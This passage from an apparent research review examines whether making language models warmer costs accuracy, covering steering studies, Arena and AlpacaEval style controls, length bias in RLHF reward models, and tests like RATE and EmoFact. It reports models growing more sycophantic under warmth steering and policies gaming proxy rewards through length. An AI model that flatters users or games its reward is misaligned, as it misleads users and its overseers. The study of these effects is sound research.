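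Damage at both ends suggests that moving activations far from their usual values harms the model whatever the tone. Comparing equal and opposite strengths can help separate this general harm from the effect of tone. Suppose accuracy falls by 10 points at +1.5 and by 6 at −1.5 (invented numbers). The average loss, 8 points, estimates the harm from distance, and half the difference, 2 points, estimates the extra harm from warmth. This assumes that coldness has the opposite effect to warmth and that both directions disturb the model equally. Kirk and colleagues summarise the benchmarks together, so their article doesn't show how large the extra harm from warmth is.

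Steering unrelated to warmth has similar limits. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, researchers steered a model along 29 internal features, on subjects as varied as refusal and American history. Accuracy on medical research questions held up within a range of steering strengths that was mostly the same for all 29. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) built style vectors into the weights of two models. They ran benchmarks only at the strength tuned for each style, and the reported scores fell by at most 1.2 points on six benchmarks but by 3.4 on TruthfulQA. Their main tests covered styles such as sad, French and rap as well as happy, so a loss of truthfulness may not be specific to a friendly tone.

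The link with sycophancy has more support. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that steering Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B towards positive emotions made both more sycophantic. An earlier post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, found that a vector built from sycophantic answers could raise or lower TruthfulQA scores. However, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes "skeptic" and "judge" vectors that reduced sycophancy without introducing errors on 16 factual questions. Sixteen questions are too few to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy, since a method that introduced errors on one question in six would still show none in a test this small about 5% of the time.

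Warmth may also consist of several parts that do not increase together. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) made separate steering vectors for acknowledging feelings, interpreting the user's situation and inviting the user to say more. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards inviting the user to say more raised the score for that behaviour by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23. At the highest steering strength, the models also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. They did not measure factual accuracy, so it remains unknown whether these parts of empathy affect it differently.

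Other studies with graded steering focus on how the output sounds. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) uses human ratings of intensity and comprehensibility. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) compares eight strengths of emotional-support steering by how positive the text is. Choosing a strength this way is itself optimisation against a measure of tone, and it doesn't check whether the content gets worse.

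### How much users like a warmer model

People's enjoyment shows the clearest rise and fall in this evidence. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 UK adults to one of five steering strengths between −1 and +1, and each person talked with the model every weekday for four weeks. Ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was peaked at about +0.5 and were lower at +1. A separate study with 297 people found no significant linear decline in coherence as steering strength increased, so incoherent answers probably do not explain the lower ratings.

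A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would therefore stop favouring extra warmth well before the extreme. But sycophancy kept rising beyond the strength that people liked best, so their enjoyment would be a poor guide to when to stop. Single conversations also overstate the appeal of relationship-seeking models, whose engagement advantage over relationship-avoiding ones fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Users did not rate the relationship-seeking models as more helpful overall.

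### Likeness to the reward-model curves

The earlier two-attribute illustration suggests what each shape would mean. Suppose training rewards tone alone, with ρ again the correlation between tone and correctness. If extreme tone also causes mistakes, average correctness changes by

√2 × ρ × d − 2k × d²,

where k measures how harmful extremes are. With k = 0.1 and ρ = −0.3, correctness falls from the start. With ρ = 0, it hardly changes at first and then falls faster and faster. With ρ = 0.3, it rises until d is about 1.1 and then falls. A sudden drop doesn't fit this formula and would suggest a switch in behaviour, such as a new answer format.

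GPT-4o-mini's mathematics scores resemble the steady decline, and Llama's TruthfulQA and Medical-o1 scores resemble the curve for ρ = 0. No measure of factual accuracy convincingly rises and then falls. Llama's gains on TruthfulQA and Medical-o1 at the second prompt were half a point or less, well within the range expected by chance. Programming scores improved on both models, so different abilities may follow different curves, and an average over all tests could hide those differences.

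The likeness to reward-model curves is therefore weak. In those experiments, quality usually rises at first because the proxy reward partly tracks it. An instruction to sound warmer gives the model no such reason to become more correct, so any rise in correctness would have to come from a link between warmth and correctness in the model's own answers, or from a side effect of the prompt, as may have happened with Llama's mathematics. The prompts and steering strengths also have no measured KL divergence, so even where the curves appear to match, only their rough shapes can be compared.

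### A test that would trace the curve

A proper test would train one model with reinforcement learning on a reward for warmth and save a checkpoint at every half unit of d, up to perhaps 6 (36 nats). Researchers should measure KL divergence on the test questions, because a policy trained on emotional conversations could change a lot on those conversations but very little on factual questions. Raters would score each answer's warmth without knowing which checkpoint wrote it, giving a second axis independent of the reward.

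Two further sets of runs would use the same prompts and algorithm. One would reward coldness, and the other, the neutral control, would use a reward unrelated to tone or correctness, such as one from a reward model with random final-layer weights. Comparing the runs at equal d would separate the effect of warmth from the effect of moving the policy. Raters would need to confirm that the neutral runs had not changed the tone, and each reward would need several runs.

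At every checkpoint, the model would answer questions that have known answers, using its own words. Each question would appear with and without a sad message and a false belief. Human checkers would judge whether the facts are right, regardless of phrasing, and count refusals separately. The test needs many questions because an initial rise in correctness might be small. By the same calculation as for the four-version experiment, 10,000 questions would measure the gap between two checkpoints to within about 0.9 points, enough to detect a rise of 2 points.

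The researchers could then fit several formulas to the checkpoints up to d = 3 and see which best predicts the rest, as Gao and colleagues did when they tested their best-of-n formula on larger values of n. If correctness fell equally in the warm and neutral runs, the cause would be distance from the starting policy. If it rose and then fell only in the warm runs, while the warmth reward kept rising, training for warmth would have produced the same kind of curve as over-optimising against a reward model. A second series of runs that rewarded both warmth and correctness, with different weights, would show how much weight on correctness is needed to prevent the fall.

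## Statistical methods that remove the effect of style

Researchers can also separate style from content without training a new model. They can use a regression on past votes to estimate how much being longer or more heavily formatted than the competing answer changed an answer's chance of winning. They can then remove that effect from a leaderboard, or from a reward model's scores before using them to train a language model.

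### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena) vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a strength score for each AI model. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked surprisingly high. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* pointed to its distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to how many requests its rival Claude refused.

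LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, added four style features to the regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. When model A meets model B,

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each β is a model's strength, each z is the relative difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The relative difference is (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the two answers' values for the feature. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, whereas 520 against 500 gives 0.02. LMSYS then normalised the features so that their coefficients could be compared. The regression estimates every β and γ together, and the βs give the style-controlled ranking.

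Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of the time when the models are equally strong.

These are some of the changes in overall rank, including ties:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
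|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and the two Claude models rose, but the leader stayed first, so these four features don't explain its position.

The coefficients depend on which features the regression includes. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists included part of the effect of length. The coefficient for length could also include the effect of something else that longer answers tend to have, such as a fuller explanation.

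### How adjustment lowers a win rate

Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles, and one answer is always twice as long as the other. A writes the longer answer in 800 battles and wins 65% of them. It writes the shorter answer in the other 200 and wins 45%, so its overall win rate is 61%.

Let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and let β be A's advantage in strength. The two win rates give two equations:

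β + γ = log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62

β − γ = log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20

The solution is β = 0.21 and γ = 0.41. When the answers are equally long, z is 0 and A's predicted win rate is 1/(1 + exp(−0.21)), or 55%. Adjusting for length cuts A's margin above 50% from 11 points to 5.

If A's answer were always longer, these battles would give only one equation and could not separate strength from length. LMSYS avoids this problem by estimating a single γ from the battles of all models. But this assumes that extra length affects votes equally whether it is padding or a worked solution.

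### Adding sentiment

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the style controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, classified the tone of each answer from its wording, using five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After adjustment for emoji count and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose.

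The tone coefficients ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, while the coefficient for length was 0.238. Their relative effects in practice depend on how the team scaled the tone classes. Emojis had almost no effect once the regression included the other features.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them and reward it for doing so. A statistical model with one coefficient per tone can't represent this preference, because it depends on the request.

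The team's examples show how easily tone can be confounded with correctness. They illustrate negative tone with a slightly irritable answer to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters. The response says seven, but the correct answer is one. If a user votes against the response because of the mistake, the regression may attribute the loss to tone.

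### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test with 805 fixed instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate. Developers could raise that score just by asking the model for longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by estimating what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

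Their regression has three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference/its standard deviation) + instruction term.

The tanh function flattens out at large values, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. After fitting the regression, the team set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win rates over all instructions. The length coefficient φ differs between models, unlike Arena's γ.

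The table shows win rates for the baseline model when prompted to be concise or detailed, and for Claude 2.1:

| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Prompting GPT-4 Turbo for more detail now raised its score by less than 2 points. Prompting it for concise answers still lowered the score by 8 points, either because some length bias remained or because the shorter answers left out something useful.

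The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, a suggestive improvement (p = 0.07). This doesn't show that the adjusted score measures content alone, because length also affects the human votes that determine the Arena ranking. A simpler explanation is that the GPT-4 judge favoured length more than people did.

The length correction can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to short length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%, although limiting the size of the length coefficient φ reduced it to 12.2%.

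### The two leaderboards in 2026

Arena still publishes style-controlled rankings. Its staff added Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public dataset of these rankings after andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that the model was missing. However, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control, the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

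Arena has also used the technique to correct for biases other than style. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the resulting votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. Scale AI, which runs a rival leaderboard, also controls for style, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

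AlpacaEval's fixed baseline is now a more serious limitation because it dates from November 2023. Current models would probably beat it so often that their scores would bunch near 100%. The correlation of 0.98 is for models from early 2024 and may not hold for today's.

Correcting a leaderboard for style leaves the underlying votes unchanged, and developers can also use those votes to train reward models. Since July 2026, Arena itself has offered a service that ranks models with reward models based on its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Such reward models can learn the voters' preference for longer responses.

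### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic comparisons of dialogue (RLCD).

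They sorted answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide, then compared average rewards within each band. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers per band, estimates the gain that remains at equal length. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|.

This reward is highest when the answer reaches a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models simulating human raters then compared each trained policy with its starting model.

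| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure of 2% is uncertain because few answers from after training were similar in length to those from before it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. In both cases, most of the reward gain on that dataset came from length.

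The length-only policies did about as well as those trained on learned rewards. Even if the simulated raters preferred longer answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training for length must therefore have changed something else that the raters liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered the policy away from repetition and towards more descriptive answers.

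They also tried to remove the bias from the training data by balancing the comparisons, so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On WebGPT, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. On Stack, however, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time.

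### Separate scores for quality and length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality within the reward model. The model has two output layers, or heads, which take the same internal state as input and produce a quality score and a length score. Training fits the sum of the two scores to human comparisons. Extra terms in the loss strengthen the length score's correlation with the number of tokens and weaken the quality score's. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they use different information. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

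With 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, the correlation between quality score and length came down to −0.03. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. The average conceals a larger change:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
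| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Calculated from these figures, the rate was about 78% for the ordinary reward model and about 73% for ODIN. ODIN still favoured longer answers more than people did, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length, possibly because training measured that correlation across answers to many different prompts. A score can be unrelated to length across prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

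Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. At each of three lengths, eight college students preferred the ODIN policies to ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The policies were small, at 7 billion parameters, and each comparison used 60 prompts.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, left the reward model unchanged and corrected its scores afterwards. This is reward calibration in the sense used earlier, and it works as follows:

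1. Score a batch of answers and record the length of each.
2. For each length, fit a straight line to the answers closest to it in length, giving the nearest ones the most weight.
3. Repeat the fit several times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the line.
4. Subtract the fitted score at an answer's length from its actual score.

Suppose a 1,000-character answer scores 2.0 and a 400-character answer to the same prompt scores 1.2. If the fitted scores for those lengths are 1.5 and 0.4, subtracting them gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.8, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. Because the method fits many short line segments, it can follow a preference for length that levels off, which a fixed penalty per character can't.

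The team tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known. The best variant, which applied a small length penalty before the local regression, raised the average score by 3.11 points. Four models got worse, by at most about a point. Local regression alone reduced the average strength of the correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

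Corrected scores also helped in training. Huang and colleagues used them to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained on those pairs with DPO. Using corrected rather than uncorrected scores raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for Gemma-2-9B. It also reduced how much DPO lowered scores on eight other benchmarks, which is better evidence of a real improvement than a win rate already adjusted for length.

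The procedure works with any feature that can be measured as a number. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text instead of length raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points on average. Correcting for flattery or confidence would require a classifier to score each answer, much as Gemini scored tone for Arena. These features are also harder to separate from correctness.

### When adjustment removes real quality

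In the earlier example, adjustment lowered A's win rate from 61% to 55%. Suppose A's longer answers won because they contained correct steps that its shorter ones left out, and users did not care about length. The votes and the adjusted figure would be the same, but the 6 points removed would reflect real quality. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

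If the reward is q + b, where q is true quality and b is an undeserved bonus for some feature, such as length, then the average reward at a given level of the feature is the average q at that level plus b. Subtracting this average removes the bonus, but it also removes any real difference in average quality between levels. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that, for any two lengths, the true difference in quality averages zero.

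The resulting error can go in either direction, as these invented numbers show:

| Feature | True difference in average quality | Undeserved bonus | Amount subtracted | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Long answers score 1 too low |
| Flattery | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Flattering answers score 1 too high |

If flattering answers are wrong more often, their lower quality offsets part of the bonus for flattery, so the correction removes too little. Confidence could behave like length. If a model is right more often when it sounds sure, the correction would penalise justified confidence.

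For questions with known answers, a better method would include correctness in the regression and subtract only the effect that flattery or confidence has among equally correct answers.

The improvements in benchmark scores suggest that correcting for length often removes more bias than information about quality. But RewardBench may exaggerate this benefit, because any correction against length helps on pairs like those Kim and colleagues criticised, where the correct answer is much shorter.

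Adjustment can also remove too little, because the effect of any feature left out of the regression stays in the result. Arena's original four features leave out warmth, confidence and willingness to answer, so a model that wins votes by flattering users keeps that advantage in its style-controlled rank. Likewise, equalising length removes only one possible source of bias in automatic judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

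If length is the only feature that wins undeserved votes, and longer answers are on average no worse than shorter ones, the true win rate lies between the raw and adjusted results. In the example, A's would be between 55% and 61%. If flattery or another unmeasured feature also wins undeserved votes, the true rate could fall outside that range. Narrowing the range requires an experiment that varies an answer's style while keeping its content the same, and LMSYS listed randomised trials among its next steps.

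## Tests that change the tone and hold the content fixed

A regression on past votes can't show whether friendlier or longer answers won because of their style or because of something else that came with it. Researchers can test the effect of tone by changing only the tone of an answer and checking whether its score moves. Language models can now do the rewriting cheaply, but they tend to change other things at the same time.

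### Why RATE rewrites twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of an answer, such as length or sentiment. They aim to estimate the average change in score when an answer gains the attribute and nothing else about it changes. A dataset contains only one version of each answer, so they use GPT-4o to write the other.

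To show what goes wrong with a single rewrite, the team used film reviews and an attribute that no sensible reward model should care about, which is whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did start with a vowel and left the others alone. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, then rewrote the result to start with a vowel again:

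| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

GPT-4o had corrected the typos without being asked. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives zero, the right answer, because both are free of typos.

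RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites for every answer and averages the differences. It subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's if the original has the attribute, and does the reverse if it doesn't. As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelt words, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores both moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

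On leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT designed one of these models to reduce several biases of an earlier model, including a bias towards length. RATE showed a smaller improvement on length than the plain comparison did, and signs that the new model penalised complexity. Some of the apparent length bias may therefore come from the test data, where longer answers also differ in other ways. If so, a correction that removes all correlation between score and length removes too much.

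The sentiment results are weaker evidence about tone than they seem. Changing "the worst movie" to "the best movie" changes what the review asserts, so a reward model whose score changes is not simply reacting to pleasant wording. A test of warmth would need an instruction to make the text sound friendlier without changing any of its claims.

### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two conditions: the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to or subtract from the score independently of the attribute. GPT-4o's typo fixes meet the first condition, but the side effects of a rewrite for warmth might not.

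Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for warmth and 0.5 for tidier prose, and subtracts 0.4 for softening firm medical advice. A cold answer scores 2.0. Its warm rewrite is tidier but softens the advice, so it scores 2.0 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 3.1. A second rewrite makes the answer cold again but keeps the tidier prose. If it also keeps the softened advice, it scores 2.1, and the difference between the two rewrites is 1.0, the correct effect of warmth. If it makes the advice firm again, it scores 2.5, and the estimated effect is only 0.6.

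RATE gives separate estimates for answers that originally have the attribute and those that don't. A large gap between the estimates could indicate this problem, but it could also reflect a real difference, since removing warmth may lower a reward model's score more than adding it raises the score.

The controls in the warmth training experiments differ in the same way. Oxford trained both its warm and cold models on rewritten replies, so its comparison resembles RATE's, whereas Shi's no-tone control is closer to a single-rewrite comparison.

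### Choosing between a plain truth and a polished mistake

RATE measures how much a score changes, but a developer also needs to know whether it changes enough for a wrong answer to outscore a correct one. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests this by comparing the scores reward models give to a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one.

Pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished can reveal differences between reward models that other pairs don't. Suppose one reward model gives 2 points for correctness and 1.2 for polish, and another gives 1 and 1.5. Both models choose the correct answer when it is at least as polished as the wrong one. When the wrong answer is more polished, the first model still chooses the correct answer, by 2 to 1.2, but the second chooses the wrong one, by 1.5 to 1. A benchmark with few pairs of this kind would rate the two models as about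 equally good.

When both answers are correct, an answer key can't show whether a reward model overvalues polish, so researchers have to compare its choices with people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj et al., 2025) examines how far preference models and people differ over features like polish.

People don't always prefer the friendlier answer. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) scored more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets for how human they sounded, a quality closely correlated with warmth. The preferred answers sounded less human on average than the rejected answers to the same prompts. In a user study, people felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers wordier and less informative. The dataset comparison holds the prompt fixed but not the content, so people could also have preferred the chosen answers because they contained more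 information.

### How SocioT Warmth works

All of these tests depend on being able to tell which of two answers is warmer. The Oxford team tracked warmth during training with SocioT Warmth, a measure that Cheng and colleagues had introduced. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate how probable a text is as the words of a friendly speaker and as the words of an unfriendly one:

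warmth = log[P(text after warm phrases)/P(text after cold phrases)].

The warm phrases are "The friend said" and versions that replace "friend" with "lover", "mentor" or "idol". The cold phrases use "stranger", "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator" instead. If GPT-2 assigns a text a 10% higher probability after the warm phrases than after the cold ones, the score is log 1.1, or about 0.10. The calculation covers only the first 300 characters, so warmth after that point doesn't affect the score.

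Four students who knew the project checked the measure. Each labelled 60 language-model outputs and 60 web texts as warm or cold, and their agreement was moderate. Texts that most of them called warm scored significantly higher than those they called cold.

The texts in this check were about different subjects, so passing it doesn't show that SocioT Warmth can pick the warmer of two answers with the same content. One high-scoring example is "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?" and one low-scoring example is "This election used FPTP" (first past the post). The first may score higher because of its subject, since a friend is likely to talk about friendship.

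### A test against human judgements of empathy

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write an empathetic and an unempathetic answer to each of a set of everyday and factual questions. The two answers were similar in length and had comparable practical content. GPT-4o-mini added a short neutral answer to each question. People rated each answer's empathy from 1 to 5, and no one saw more than one answer to the same question. The team took the median rating of each answer and checked how often automatic evaluators ranked a pair of answers in the same order as people did.

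SocioT Warmth agreed with the human order 31% of the time, compared with 80% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. These figures average two very different tests:

| Evaluator | Similar length (%) | Against a short neutral answer (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocioT Warmth | 50.7 | 11.7 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o | 57.2 | 98.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.7 | 99.7 | 79.7 |
| Shi's five-level classifier | 60.7 | 90.7 | 75.7 |
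| Shi's regression model | 58.3 | 97.0 | 77.7 |

Most of the gap comes from the second column. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so 11.7% means SocioT Warmth consistently preferred the short neutral answer. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight short replies they wrote by hand. "Just OK." scored highest, at 0.187, and a three-part message of sympathy scored lowest, at 0.091.

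No evaluator did well when the answers were of similar length. The best was right 61% of the time, and SocioT Warmth was 9 points behind Gemini. The scoring counted near-ties as disagreements, so guessing would probably score a little below 50%, and SocioT Warmth may have been slightly better than chance.

To make these pairs hard, the team had toned down stock apologies and reassurances so that evaluators couldn't rely on them. In one case, a user has packed all the forks before eating a takeaway. The empathetic answer begins by acknowledging how frustrating this is, while the unempathetic one begins "These things happen to everyone", which some people would find comforting. An automatic check had confirmed that the empathetic answer in each pair gave the stronger signal of empathy. If that check used a language model, the benchmark may favour language-model judges.

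Shi and colleagues trained the evaluators in the last two rows of the table. They fine-tuned a small text-reading network on about 45,000 passages with empathy ratings, drawn from conversations and essays responding to news stories. Of the four versions they made, three agreed with people 76–78% of the time overall, close to the rates for the much larger judges, and the fourth agreed 70% of the time.

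### Two checks of two different things

These results are compatible with the Oxford team's own validation, in which Ibrahim and colleagues report that people found the warm models' answers warmer than the original models'. Their raters judged the trained models, whereas Shi's test assessed the measuring instrument.

A measure that is unreliable on single pairs of answers can still compare two models reliably when averaged over many answers. Suppose the warmer of two answers gets the higher score only 55% of the time. With 1,500 answers per model, the number in Oxford's validation set, the warmer model's average would be about five standard errors higher, assuming normally distributed scores and independent answers. Averaging reduces random error, but not a consistent bias such as a tendency to score short texts higher.

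The bias towards short texts probably matters less in the Oxford study than in Shi's. On the test questions, answers from both the warm and the original models averaged well over 300 characters, so with the limit, SocioT Warmth would usually score the same amount of text from each. Shi's neutral answers, by contrast, were often a single sentence.

The two teams also measured different qualities, since Shi's raters scored empathy rather than warmth. A cheerful reply to a history question can be warm without responding to anyone's feelings.

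Shi and colleagues also ran SocioT Warmth on their own fine-tuned models. Scores rose after warm training in all three models, for example from 0.0094 to 0.0142 for Llama. But for Qwen3, the version trained to adapt its tone scored highest, while five of Shi's six other evaluators scored that version below even the untrained model. The measure seems able to detect a large change in style but not to rank similar models.

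The human ratings are therefore the better evidence that Oxford's models became warmer, and the accuracy losses don't depend on SocioT Warmth at all. The claim that warmth levelled off after two passes through the training data relies more on that measure. The score is based on the first 300 characters, so it could have levelled off only because the openings had stopped changing.

### Changing the user's tone instead

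Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the user's tone. To build the EmoFact test, Shi and colleagues added an emotional sentence to 1,664 questions. The sentence was sad, angry, happy or desperate and came either before or after the question, which makes eight versions of each question and 13,312 in all. Because the question itself is never reworded, its correct answer can't be changed by accident.

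Position turned out to matter a great deal. The earlier average for the original Llama, a fall from 43% to 29% on medical reasoning, hides the fact that almost all of the loss came from sentences placed after the question:

| Test and model | No emotion (%) | Emotion before (%) | Emotion after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reasoning, original Llama | 43 | 42 | 17 |
| Medical reasoning, warm Llama | 53 | 51 | 48 |
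| Medical reasoning, original DeepSeek | 51 | 47 | 43 |
| MASK honesty, original Llama | 36 | 35 | 60 |
| MASK honesty, warm Llama | 29 | 33 | 44 |
| MASK honesty, original DeepSeek | 62 | 68 | 74 |
| School mathematics, original Llama | 44 | 53 | 57 |

Shi and colleagues suggest that emotional messages make models more careful and honest. The results in the table could also mean that the model responds to the last thing the user wrote and neglects the task. A model that did this would answer a medical question wrongly or not at all. It would also avoid lying on MASK, where the task is to write something false, if it offered comfort instead. Distraction can't explain all the results, though, because Llama's mathematics improved regardless of where the emotional sentence appeared.

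EmoFact has no control that adds a neutral sentence, such as "I'm writing this on my laptop", in the same two positions. This would help to separate the effect of emotion from that of any interruption. The medical and MASK rows are also based on only 100 questions each, so differences of a few points mean little.

Some of the sentences would be strange in real use. After a problem about typing speed, one user writes of "drowning in despair with no way to break free". A model that replies with a crisis line loses a mark for mathematics, but it may have responded sensibly to the person. EmoFact holds the correct answer fixed, but the best reply could still differ between a desperate user and a calm one.

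### Leaks, exact matches and judges

Rewriting an answer for tone can change its content. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to offer "sincere reassurance" and gentle comfort with difficult information. Reassurance is partly a claim, because telling a patient not to worry implies that the risk is low, even if every number in the answer is unchanged.

One way to protect facts may be to hide them while changing the style. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization* (Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya, 2026) replaced names, order numbers and products in customer-support messages with placeholders, steered the model towards an empathetic or formal style, and then put the checked details back. More of the details survived than with steering alone, but the improvement was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the overall recovery rate was modest. Placeholders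 also can't protect meaning that depends on ordinary words, such as the difference between "stop taking it" and "you may want to stop".

How researchers score answers can create an apparent effect of tone or hide a real one. For example, exact-match scoring can reject a correct answer because it is chatty, which could explain some of the small losses on TriviaQA in EmoFact.

A more generous marker can make the opposite mistake. Oxford's warm Qwen-32B was asked in which North African country the designer Yves Saint Laurent was born. It correctly named Algeria, then added as a "fun fact" that the family moved to France when he was six months old. He lived in Oran until his late teens. A marker that looks only for the expected answer would accept this reply as correct and miss the error in the friendly aside.

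Judge models can also be biased towards certain styles. In both warmth studies, GPT-4o wrote the warm training replies and graded many of the results, so a bias towards its own phrasing could affect the scores. Shi's empathy judge agreed well with human ratings on CounselBench, with a weighted kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the team chose the one of five prompts that agreed best with those same ratings, so the figure is probably a little high.

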